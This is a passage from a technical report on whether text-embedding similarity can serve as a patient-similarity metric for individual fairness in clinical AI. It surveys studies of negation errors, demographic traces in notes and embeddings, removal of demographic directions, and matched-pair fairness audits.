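Changing one sentence also moves the embedding less in a longer note. Suppose a note's embedding is the average of 20 sentence vectors, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. If an edit replaces one of them with a vector of the same length at right angles to all 20, the cosine between the old and new notes is still 19/20 = 0.95. If the new vector instead points in the opposite direction to the one it replaces, the cosine is 18/20 = 0.90. Real models do not combine sentences this simply, but the example shows how two notes can have similar embeddings even when the vector for the changed sentence is very different.

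Even in a single long sentence, negation can change the embedding less than a minor rewording does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR embedding model and a sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

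Finally, as with the gallbladder patients, a single distance has to serve every purpose. Cao warns that retraining a model to recognise negation may make it worse at tasks that depend on topic, such as search.

### Is cosine similarity itself arbitrary?

There is also a mathematical objection. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that for some models the cosine between two embeddings depends on arbitrary details of training. They studied simple recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the entry-by-entry products).

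Suppose a user has the vector (3, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first entry of each film by 3 and dividing the first entry of the user by 3 changes the user to (1, 1) and the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, both versions fit the data equally well. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that gave every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

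They proved this for linear models trained with one common objective. A second objective, which penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, gives unique cosines, but they left open whether those are the best measure of similarity. They expected deep models to have similar or worse problems, but did not prove it.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the arbitrariness comes from training without regard to angles, and that it disappears if training keeps every item vector at length 1. The proof has a gap, because both versions of the films in the example above can have length 1 (divide the first pair by √2 and the second by √10), and a rescaling still turns one into the other. With many items pointing in varied directions, no such rescaling would keep all the lengths at 1, so the conclusion should hold for most realistic data.

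Text-embedding models mostly avoid the problem because contrastive training usually computes its loss from the cosine itself, so a change that altered the cosines would also alter the loss. Steck and colleagues listed training on cosine similarity as a remedy.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes more generally how reversibly stretching or skewing an embedding space preserves all its information but changes the cosines. The embeddings may therefore contain the information a hospital needs even if the cosine doesn't reflect it. This mathematical objection is no reason to dismiss text embeddings outright, but even when training makes the cosine unique, it can rate texts with opposite meanings as similar.

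### How opposites, abbreviations and numbers score

Cao's first example is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters had judged it almost equivalent (0.96 out of 1) to another headline, about a polar bear study that may boost the fight against obesity. Cao used nine embedding models to compare the original with this paraphrase and with a simple negation. Eight models scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

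The pattern held across a large collection of sentence pairs, in which Cao compared each sentence with its partner and with its own negation. When people had rated the partner as very different (0 to 0.2), the negation was closer to the sentence in 99% of cases, averaged over the models. When they had rated the partner 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in about half of cases. The partner was usually closer, in 77% of cases, only when its rating was above 0.8. On average, these models placed a negation about as close to the original sentence as a sentence that people would call roughly equivalent.

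Medical phrases give similar results. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, needed a way to check free-text answers that language models had extracted from pathology and radiology reports. They compared three embedding models on 16 pairs of short phrases. MiniLM and MPNet are general-purpose, and the third was trained on medical text. Seven of the pairs show the main problems:

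| Phrases | Same meaning? | MiniLM | MPNet | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHF / Congestive heart failure | Yes | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| RCC / Renal cell carcinoma | Yes | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | Yes | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Stage II cancer / Stage 2 cancer | Yes | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | No | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Evidence of tumour / No evidence of tumour | No | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
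| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | No | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

In all three models, "Evidence of tumour" is closer to its negation than "Heart attack" is to "Myocardial infarction". In the medical model, the two tumour phrases are 0.04 apart. Suppose two patients were described only by these phrases, and only the one with a tumour needed surgery. For any classifier that satisfied the fairness condition, the probabilities of error for the two patients would sum to at least 0.96.

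The medical model raises the similarity between "CHF" and its full name from 0.20 or 0.27 in the general models to 0.74, but some of this apparent progress is a shift of the whole scale. It raises almost every score. None of the 16 pairs scores below 0.67 with it, and "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck", two unrelated parts of the body, score 0.77. The two general models put "CHF" slightly closer to its full name than "Bladder" to "Head-and-neck", and the medical model reverses that order. These hand-picked examples are too few to give an error rate. Based on them, Spaanderman and colleagues advised against relying on the medical model for negation and uncertainty, though they chose it for their own work.

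The match between "Stage II" and "Stage 2" shows only that the models give similar embeddings to two ways of writing the same number. A fairness metric must also separate phrases when the number itself changes. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *QureRadEmbed* with radiology phrases and a general embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They checked whether each phrase had a higher cosine similarity to a phrase with a matching size than to one with a different size. It did 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For left and right, the figure was 66%, which is still too low for decisions such as which kidney to remove.

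Embedding distance tracks meaning no better for instructions than for descriptions. Frias collected 56 changes that broke the meaning of an instruction, and their cosine similarities with the originals ran from 0.83 to above 0.999. Fifteen faithful rewordings covered almost the same range, from 0.87 to 0.99. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness scored 0.96. Changing a quantity or unit, or weakening "must" to "should", was even harder to detect than negation, because the faithful rewordings usually ended up further from the original than the altered version did. A tenfold change in a dose could easily have the same effect.

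Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, shows how such an error can enter a diagnosis. NSIDDx is a research system that converts a patient's history into standard symptom terms. If it finds no literal match, it uses a medical embedding model to find a term with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Singh tested it on 750 published case reports and found 26 cases in which a symptom the patient denied became a positive term. A denial of coughing up blood became "Hemoptysis" (coughing up blood), a denial of pain became "Pain insensitivity" (an inability to feel pain), and an unremarkable family history became hereditary fructose intolerance. Singh does not report how many denials the system handled correctly, so we can't calculate an error rate. Still, a metric built on those terms would have put a patient who denied a symptom close to patients who had it.

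Singh applied the same 0.7 threshold when scoring the diagnoses. In 500 randomly sampled cases, one of the system's first five diagnoses matched the true one 75% of the time by embedding similarity, 34% by shared words, and 7% exactly. Some of the extra matches must be synonyms that word matching would miss, but others may be related diseases. Singh acknowledges that only expert review could determine how many are.

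### Are the nearest neighbours clinically alike?

A metric could have every fault that phrase tests look for and still, on average, find patients who resemble each other. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, using 14,164 records of patients with 11 types of cancer, all from one hospital in Boston. The task was to predict from the discharge summary whether a patient would die within 90 days of leaving hospital, as 16% did.

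Zhan and colleagues tested a method that shows a language model similar patients and their outcomes before asking about a new patient. Anil and colleagues had earlier reported gains from this method. For each of 5,666 test records, Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open language model, five example patients with the same type of cancer, chosen either at random or by embedding similarity. They also asked the question in matching words with no examples.

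They used three retrievers to find similar patients: the embedding model from the earlier study; Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer and stronger embedding model; and TF-IDF, which matches notes by the distinctive words they share. They did not use TF-IDF to choose examples for the final test patients, so the main results concern the two embedding models.

Zhan and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a patient who died has a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To test the neighbours directly, they also left out the language model and used the number of deaths among the five examples as the prediction.

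| How they chose the five examples | AUROC of the examples' deaths alone | Change in the language model's AUROC from adding the examples |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.52 | −0.043 |
| Earlier study's embedding model | 0.72 | −0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.75 | −0.019 |

The first column of results favours embeddings. Since all the candidates had the same type of cancer, the neighbours' deaths could predict the patient's death only if the embeddings captured more detail than the diagnosis. Neighbours found by the earlier study's model also shared the patient's type of admission more often than random patients did (43% against 24%), and were more often discharged to the same kind of place (39% against 27%).

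But these averages are modest. Most neighbours had come into hospital by a different route from the patient. For 48% of the test records, all five neighbours had the same outcome, nearly always survival. This is only slightly more than chance would produce, since at a death rate of 16%, five patients chosen at random would all survive about 42% of the time.

Examples of any kind made the language model worse at ranking patients (second column). Its AUROC was 0.858 with the patient's note alone. Examples of similar patients chosen by the earlier study's model worked no better than random ones. The difference in AUROC was 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.018), within the 0.03 margin the researchers had set for equivalence. Examples chosen with Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat random ones by 0.021, but the note alone was still better. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, also did best without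 examples.

Accuracy, however, rose from 75% with the note alone to 83% with examples, whether the examples were random or similar patients. Adding examples also reduced the share of patients the language model predicted would die from 36% to 18%, much nearer the true rate. Predicting that every patient would survive was 84% accurate.

Including more deaths among the examples shifted the prediction towards death, even when the researchers had drawn the examples at random, so that the outcomes held no information about the patient. Shuffling the outcomes among the five neighbours made no detectable difference, but in nearly half the records all five had the same outcome, so shuffling could not change anything.

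This null result is weak evidence about whether the neighbours were clinically alike. The patient's own note predicted death much better than the neighbours' outcomes did, so even a well-chosen neighbour had little to add and could distract the model. Five extra notes also lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 tokens to 16,000, which may have hurt performance regardless of what the notes contained. The equivalence holds for only one embedding model, and the researchers set its margin after seeing results for three of the cancers. The study's random control does show that a gain in accuracy after adding similar cases is not evidence that similarity caused the gain. Wang and colleagues' experiment with Metric-Fair Prompting had no such control.

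For a fairness metric, the more useful finding is the AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, which means that embedding neighbours share some of what determines whether a cancer patient dies soon. They may still need different drugs, and an average over thousands of patients would barely change if a few neighbours differed in an allergy.

### What medical and newer models change

Training on examples with opposite meanings helps models distinguish a finding from its absence. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examines CheXagent, a model that links chest X-rays with text. Before this training, the embeddings of descriptions with and without a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) were mixed together, but afterward they formed separate clusters. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that a text-embedding model did significantly better on negation tests after training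 on examples written by a large language model, and about as well as before on general tests.

Cao's remedy leaves the embedding model unchanged and reweights its output. For each entry k of the embedding, Cao computes v(k), the average amount by which that entry makes a paraphrase more similar to a sentence than its negation is. The entry then gets the weight

w(k) = e^(a·v(k)) / Σ e^(a·v(i)),

where the sum runs over all the entries and a larger a gives more weight to those that detect negation. This significantly improved the results on tests of negation. Cao recommends using the weights only for tasks where negation matters and keeping the original embedding for the rest, which in effect means using different metrics for different tasks.

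Reweighting can work only if the embedding already encodes negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that embeddings do encode it in models that link images and text. Adding "not" to a phrase moved the phrase's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The failure came from the similarity score, which did not use that shift properly.

In the most extensive medical attempt to make embedding distance follow clinical meaning, Prabhu and colleagues retrained Qwen3-Embedding-4B on over a million radiology reports. Their training examples specified how much a difference in size, side, severity or certainty should count. On short synthetic descriptions, the new model ranked ten such attributes correctly 99.6% of the time on average. In searches using 17 short queries about a finding, 17% of the original model's top ten results reported the finding as absent,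 compared with none of the new model's.

Whole reports remained difficult. The researchers changed the side of a finding in one sentence of a report and checked whether the altered report scored lower against the original than a harmless paraphrase did. They tested the new model's whole-report cosine alongside two alternatives. One used the same embedding model to match reports sentence by sentence, with a rule for spotting abnormal findings. The other was GREEN, a language model that compares the two reports and lists the errors.

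| Method | X-ray reports: wrong side scored lower | CT reports: wrong side scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between whole reports | 10% | 7% |
| Sentence-by-sentence comparison | 45% | 63% |
| GREEN | 81% | 78% |

Even after specialised training, the cosine similarity between whole reports was usually higher for the report with the wrong side than for the correct paraphrase. GREEN did far better but took about 2.8 seconds per pair. At that speed, comparing every pair among the 1,273 MedQA cases would take about 26 days on the same hardware.

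The improvements also made the model worse in other ways. In an intermediate version, a match in size could hide a mismatch in side. Further training fixed that, but accuracy on an older test of size fell from 99.8% to 70.7%. The final model's cosines also agreed less with human ratings of sentence similarity than the original model's did. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that no single score does best on every attribute. They found that small add-ons could compute a separate similarity for each attribute from the same embedding, which would show both a match in size and a mismatch in side.

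The choice of model matters even without special training. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two strongest of nine set-ups distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Real notes are not matched for word overlap, though, and two doctors describing the same illness may share few words.

Instruction-following embedding models are another possible remedy. They read a description of the task along with the text, so in principle one model could put Nora near Petra for choosing an antibiotic and near Omar for judging fitness for surgery. There is little evidence so far that they do this reliably for clinical decisions. Prabhu and colleagues ran all their models without instructions. In Cao's polar bear example, a version of multilingual E5 trained to follow instructions did better than the other eight models, but it still scored the negation and the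 paraphrase equally. A hospital could test such a model by instructing it to compare patients for a penicillin prescription and measuring whether Nora moves away from Nell while two differently worded notes about the same patient stay together.

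## Does embedding distance carry race, sex or class into the comparison?

Errors caused by wording can follow a patient's race, sex or social class, which makes them more troubling than random errors. These attributes may enter an embedding in two ways. The writer of a note may state the attribute, as in "54-year-old Black woman, uninsured", or may reveal it through vocabulary, level of detail and omissions, which remain after the stated words are deleted.

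### Traces of race in clinical notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested how well models could learn to predict a patient's race from nursing notes without explicit mentions of race. They used notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at a New York hospital, all of whom had described themselves as Black or white. Before training the models, they deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and in New York also the area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that could indicate race.

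The best model for predicting race from the notes reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Guessing would give 0.5. After the researchers deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUROC there was still 0.73.

Some of the predictive words reflect disease. "Sickle" (from sickle cell disease), "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) predicted that a patient was Black. Others reflect what nurses noticed or chose to write down. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was white. There is no clinical reason for bruises to be rarer in Black patients, and nurses may be missing them on darker skin. In Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients.

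A good metric would count sickle cell disease as a difference between two patients whenever it bears on the decision, but would ignore a mention of a husband when the decision is which antibiotic to prescribe. A bruise that nobody recorded is a harder problem, because no adjustment to the embedding can supply the missing information.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten of the Boston notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The model would have done little better on the same ten notes, because the researchers had deliberately picked four that it got right, four that it got wrong and two for which its prediction was uncertain. Still, a clinician who reviews pairs of notes for a fairness audit probably won't notice when race has added to the embedding distance between them.

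Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, counted words in notes from MIMIC-III, which is also the source of the Boston notes above. "Refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.75 times in white patients' notes. These counts can't show whether Black patients refused care more often or whether staff described the same behaviour more harshly.

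The amount of text also differs between groups. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that, among children assessed for anxiety, boys' notes averaged about 540 words longer than girls', and white patients' notes about 180 words longer than other patients'. A shorter note leaves out details, so two equally ill children may look different if their notes differ in length.

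### Traces inside the models

Soetan's main test was of ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on the MIMIC-III notes. Soetan hid one word in each of 98 sentences from those notes and inserted eight combinations of race and gender in turn. ClinicalBERT gave "agreed" and "requested" lower probabilities for Black men and women than for white men in the same sentences. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word counts in the notes, so Soetan concludes that the model mostly creates its own bias instead of copying it from the data. That conclusion is shaky, because about 16 of the 32 would run in the opposite direction by chance, and another passage of the paper puts the number of significant findings at 17. The audit does show that stating a race or gender changes the probabilities ClinicalBERT gives to other words in the sentence, but it does not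 measure distances between embeddings.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for where a language model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, stores a patient's gender. When they asked it for short descriptions of patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were female. They then took the numbers that one middle layer computes for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male", at least doubled them, and inserted them while the model processed the same request. Every description was then of a man. Race was more spread out across the model, and the same technique only sometimes changed it.

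Inserting the numbers for "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, had the same effect. In sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers for whom the model had used "she", it changed the pronoun to "he" in 25 of 26 cases. A diagnosis can therefore bring a patient's sex into the model's representation even if the note never mentions it. Like the ClinicalBERT audit, this experiment shows that the model encodes and uses the attribute, but it doesn't measure how far apart the model places two patients.

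Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied vectors closer to text embeddings in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They ran hospital discharge notes through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and trained classifiers to predict patients' recorded race from the resulting vectors. With five racial groups, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right about 32% of the time using the average of all the token vectors, and about 23% using only the last token's vector. For recorded sex, where chance is 50%, classifiers using vectors from a fine-tuned version of the model were right 99.7% of the time with the average and 76.9% with the last token. The 99.7% figure is unsurprising because every note in the dataset had a "Sex" field.

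The model's task was to write summaries, and nobody had trained its vectors to measure similarity. But the gap between 32% and 23% suggests that the pooling step can affect how much information about a patient's race an embedding contains, and few hospitals would think to ask about that step.

None of these studies tested income or insurance status. Liu and colleagues list insurance and other signs of social class among the attributes that may need separate audits.

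### Recoverable does not mean distant

A classifier can find an attribute that hardly affects distance. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that one of its coordinates is +a for one group of patients and −a for the other. If c is the cosine between two patients' remaining coordinates, their embedding distance is

1 − (1 − a²)c − a² if they belong to the same group, and

1 − (1 − a²)c + a² if they belong to different groups.

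Belonging to different groups thus adds 2a² to the distance. This is only 0.02 when a = 0.1 and about 0.15 when a = 0.27, but in both cases a classifier that reads this coordinate identifies the group every time. High accuracy in recovering race from an embedding therefore doesn't show how much race adds to the distance.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the difference matters in practice in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. They tried to recover patients' sex, age and race from the image embeddings of six models. One of their classifiers predicts the attribute from the patients with the nearest embeddings, so it succeeds only if distance reflects the attribute. Another is a small neural network, which can use any pattern it learns from the embeddings. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

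| Attribute | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.56 to 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Age | 0.54 to 0.77 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Race | 0.53 to 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.80 |

All six models encoded race, but race had little influence on which patients were neighbours. Sex had a strong influence in some models and little in others. These models embed images, so text embeddings may behave differently. A nearest-neighbour test can also miss a small, consistent gap between groups because it checks only the closest patients, whereas the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair.

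A direct test for text would check whether equally ill patients' notes lie further apart when the patients come from different groups than when they come from the same group. A brief search found no such test, though one may exist.

The closest evidence comes from *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added a phrase giving the patient's age, sex and race, in 24 combinations, to 36,562 impressions, the short conclusions that radiologists write about chest X-rays. Using the text encoder of an image generator, they measured how far the phrase moved each text's embedding. The shortest quarter of the impressions, with 1 to 11 words, moved 2.8 times as far as the longest quarter, with 29 to 59 words. In their fitted curve, doubling the length of the text cut the movement by about 37%.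 Stating a patient's race may therefore move the embedding of a one-line triage note much more than that of a long discharge summary.

This analysis measures the cosine between a text with the added phrase and the same text without it, not between a Black patient's text and a white patient's. The Black and white versions may both move in much the same direction. Without the added phrase, simple classifiers could barely recover race or sex from the impressions. Their accuracy was 0.26 for race, where chance is 0.25, and 0.55 for sex, where chance is 0.50. Nursing notes reveal far more because they include remarks about skin and visitors, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one type of document applies to another.

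### What a gap between groups permits

An embedding could weaken the fairness test if, in an invented example, it placed equally ill patients 0.05 apart when they belong to the same group and 0.20 apart when they don't.

| Two equally ill patients | Embedding distance | Largest difference in predicted risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both Black | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both white | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One Black, one white | 0.20 | 0.20 |

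The condition is most lenient where people fear discrimination. A sepsis model that gives every white patient a risk of 0.35 and every Black patient a risk of 0.15 satisfies it for every pair. If the alert fires at 0.30, it fires for all the white patients and none of the Black ones.

Changing the scale doesn't solve this. Dividing every distance by four lowers the limit between groups to 0.05, but it also lowers the limit within each group to 0.0125, so the condition still allows four times as much difference between a Black and a white patient as between two patients of the same race.

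A simulation by Adam and colleagues suggests how such a model could arise. They took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients, with explicit mentions of race removed, and randomly assigned an imaginary condition to half the patients. They then assigned treatment for it less often to Black patients and trained a model on these decisions. When the treatment rates for eligible Black and white patients differed by 30 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by nearly 10 points. A fairness test should catch this gap, but it may not if its metric comes from an embedding of the same notes. The traces of race that the model learned to use may also increase the measured distance between Black and white patients, and the test allows larger differences in treatment between patients who are farther apart.

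### The Earthmover distance

In their theorem on when individual fairness produces equal rates between groups, Dwork and colleagues measure how far apart two groups are by the Earthmover distance. Imagine each group as a pile of earth of the same total weight, spread over the places where the metric puts its members. Moving earth costs the amount moved times the distance it travels. The Earthmover distance is the lowest cost of turning one pile into the other:

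d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the share of group S that the plan moves from x to y. The plan has to use up all of S and produce exactly T.

For two small groups of equal size, this amounts to finding the best way to pair them off. Suppose two Black patients, B1 and B2, and two white patients, W1 and W2, have these distances:

| | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
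| B2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Pairing B1 with W1 and B2 with W2 gives an average distance of 0.10, while the other pairing gives 0.30. The Earthmover distance is the smaller of the two, 0.10. In the earlier example, every Black patient is 0.20 from every white patient, so every pairing averages 0.20 and the Earthmover distance is 0.20.

The pairing also shows why the theorem holds. Under the Lipschitz condition, the risks of two paired patients differ by no more than the distance between them, so the average risks of the two groups differ by no more than the average distance across the pairs. This is true of any pairing, so the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit.

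Dwork and colleagues also proved that if d is a true metric and never exceeds 1, some classifier that satisfies the condition reaches this limit. The condition therefore guarantees nearly equal rates only when the Earthmover distance is small. The pairing argument doesn't use the triangle inequality, so the upper limit also holds for one minus cosine. The proof that some classifier reaches the limit needs a true metric, so with one minus cosine the largest possible gap may be smaller than the Earthmover distance.

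In one of their examples, a minority makes up 100 of a population of 1,000. The metric places 90 of them in a cluster with 90 people from the majority, far from everyone else. A lender could show this cluster a deliberately hostile advertisement and drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority, without breaking the condition. A clinic could do the same with an inconvenient booking system for patients whose notes fall into one cluster.

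When a disease is more common in one group, a good metric should put the groups some distance apart, so a large Earthmover distance between all Black and all white patients is not always a fault. Comparing only patients with the same diagnosis and severity is more informative. The Earthmover distance between Black and white patients in that comparison limits how differently a model can treat the two groups, on average, when their need is the same. A hospital would also need a baseline, since even two random halves of the same group will be some distance apart.

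### Removing demographic directions

For groups that lie far apart, Dwork and colleagues suggest, among other options, replacing the metric with the most similar one that brings the groups close together. With embeddings, researchers attempt something like this by deleting the direction that separates the groups. If u is a vector of length 1 that points from one group's average embedding towards the other's, each embedding e becomes

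e′ = e − (e · u)u.

In the ±a example, this deletes the coordinate and removes the extra distance of 2a². A more refined method, LEACE, makes the two groups' averages identical while changing the embeddings as little as possible. No linear classifier can then predict group membership better than by giving everyone the same prediction, at least on the data used to fit LEACE.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover an attribute after LEACE has deleted it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs, for 85 pairs of attributes and four models. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the deleted attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. They did not check how much of the remaining information affects cosine similarity.

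Removing race from one vector may also leave it in another. Liu and colleagues retrained their language model so that the last token's vector would hide race, and classifiers then guessed race correctly from that vector only 20.3% of the time, which is about chance. Using the average of the same model's token vectors, they were still right about 32% of the time. When the researchers targeted the average itself, the lowest accuracy they achieved was 31%. Instructing the model to stay neutral about race left race about as easy to recover, and 46% of the model's summaries now contained words such as "race" or "racial identity", which had hardly ever appeared before.

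A deeper problem arises when the attribute and the illness go together. Suppose an illness affects 60% of men and 20% of women, and one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. Men average 0.6 on this coordinate and women 0.2, only because more men are ill. Subtracting 0.4 from every man makes the averages equal:

| Patient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ill man | 1.0 | 0.6 |
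| Ill woman | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Healthy man | 0 | −0.4 |
| Healthy woman | 0 | 0 |

Before the adjustment, an ill man and an ill woman had the same value. Now they are 0.4 apart, and the ill man is closer to the healthy woman than before. The adjustment was meant to remove sex from the comparison, but it made the comparison depend on sex when it hadn't previously.

He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. If the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, an embedding can't have equal group averages both overall and within each diagnosis unless ill and healthy patients also have the same average embedding. They tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the diagnosis was a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. They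 compared LEACE with their own version of it, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis.

| AUROC for detecting | Original embedding | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

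Ordinary LEACE greatly weakened the linear classifier for the disease and still left the tube fairly easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. Their version hid the tube about as well and kept most of the information about the disease. Another method, which subtracts the difference between the groups' averages as in the example of the ill men, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect within each diagnosis than it was in the original embedding.

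The chest-tube result is only an analogy for sex, age or race, but the proof covers any two-valued attribute. The version that works within each diagnosis also suits a fairness metric better, because it is meant to bring equally ill patients together and leave real differences in illness alone. But it needs enough patients from each group with and without the diagnosis. Only 170 of the X-rays had a tube but no collapsed lung, so the estimate for that group was rough. A hospital with few Asian patients who have a given disease would have the same problem.

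Deleting a direction also affects every decision that uses the embedding, including those where sex or age is clinically relevant, such as whether to prescribe isotretinoin. Because "prostate cancer" carries information about sex in OLMo, deleting the sex direction might also remove some information about the diagnosis. A hospital that removes demographic directions should therefore do so separately for each decision.

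## Can clinicians' choices and judgements supply a better metric?

A hospital can build its metric from variables clinicians choose or comparisons they make, instead of repairing an embedding. Researchers have rarely tried either in medicine. In *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare*, Anderson and Visweswaran searched four databases for work on individual fairness published between January 2013 and November 2024. They kept 32 of about 2,500 articles, and six of the 32 concerned health care.

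Even those six offer little help with comparing patients. One is the child welfare study by Cheng and colleagues, and two mainly discuss concepts, such as what makes a clinical trial fair. The other three used clinical data to study survival, deaths from a drug-resistant infection, and ways of estimating fetal age from brain scans. As Anderson and Visweswaran describe them, none involved asking clinicians how alike two patients are.

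Matos and colleagues found only two individual fairness metrics among 63. They explain that such metrics are difficult and sometimes controversial to put into practice, and add that it remains unclear how the six health studies measured individual fairness. Their count leaves out counterfactual criteria, which ten of the 32 articles in the other review used, so it somewhat understates the interest in fairness to individuals.

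### Matching patients on chosen variables

EquiLense, a newer tool, compares patients on variables its user selects. Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) present it in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, and in the paper's April 2026 version they test it on the records of 59,047 surgical patients aged 50 or over. They trained one model to predict delirium (sudden confusion) after surgery, which 14.9% of the patients developed, and another to predict readmission within 30 days.

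EquiLense treats race, sex and insurance as sensitive attributes. The clinical variables are age, body mass index, pain before surgery, a score for other illnesses, recent opioid use, mental health diagnoses, type of anaesthesia and type of operation. EquiLense lists these as numbers for each patient and computes the cosine between two patients' lists. The formula is the same as for text embeddings, but each entry in the list is a variable a clinician can name.

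Two patients match if one minus their cosine is at most 0.01, a threshold that users can change. For each matched pair, the tool takes the absolute difference between the two predicted risks. It then averages these differences over the n matched pairs that join a patient x from group A to a patient y from group B:

MPPD(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |p(x) − p(y)|.

MPPD stands for mean predicted probability difference. If one pair has predicted risks of 0.78 and 0.63 and another has 0.65 and 0.95, the differences are 0.15 and 0.30, and the MPPD is 0.225. These are the results for the delirium model:

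| Group | Matched with White patients | Matched within the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Black | 0.092 | 0.061 |
| Non-Hispanic other | 0.103 | 0.081 |
| Native American | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Asian | 0.119 | 0.063 |

The predicted risks of matched White and Asian patients differed by 0.119 on average, compared with 0.074 for two matched White patients. Xu and colleagues highlight this gap of 0.045. The gap is larger when the comparison is with two matched Asian patients, whose predicted risks differed by only 0.063 (last column). The same column shows that predicted risks differed more between matched Hispanic and White patients than between two matched Hispanic patients, although they differed no more than between two matched White patients.

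Retraining the model without race substantially reduced the differences between most groups and lowered its AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.77. The original model had apparently used race to distinguish between patients whom the tool classed as similar, with almost no gain in accuracy. A developer could act on that finding without resolving every dispute about the metric.

### What a gap can and cannot prove

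Xu and colleagues present the MPPD as a screening tool. They say a large value may reflect a biased model, a poor definition of similarity or a clinically appropriate distinction, and that determining which requires further investigation and clinical judgement.

The formula also discards the direction of each difference. Suppose a White patient has a predicted risk of 0.30 and the matched Asian patient 0.20, and in a second pair these risks are reversed. The MPPD is 0.10, although neither group has higher predictions on average. A value of 0.119 could therefore mean that the model overestimates risk for one group, or that its predictions for matched pairs differ in both directions. Averaging the signed differences as well would help distinguish the two.

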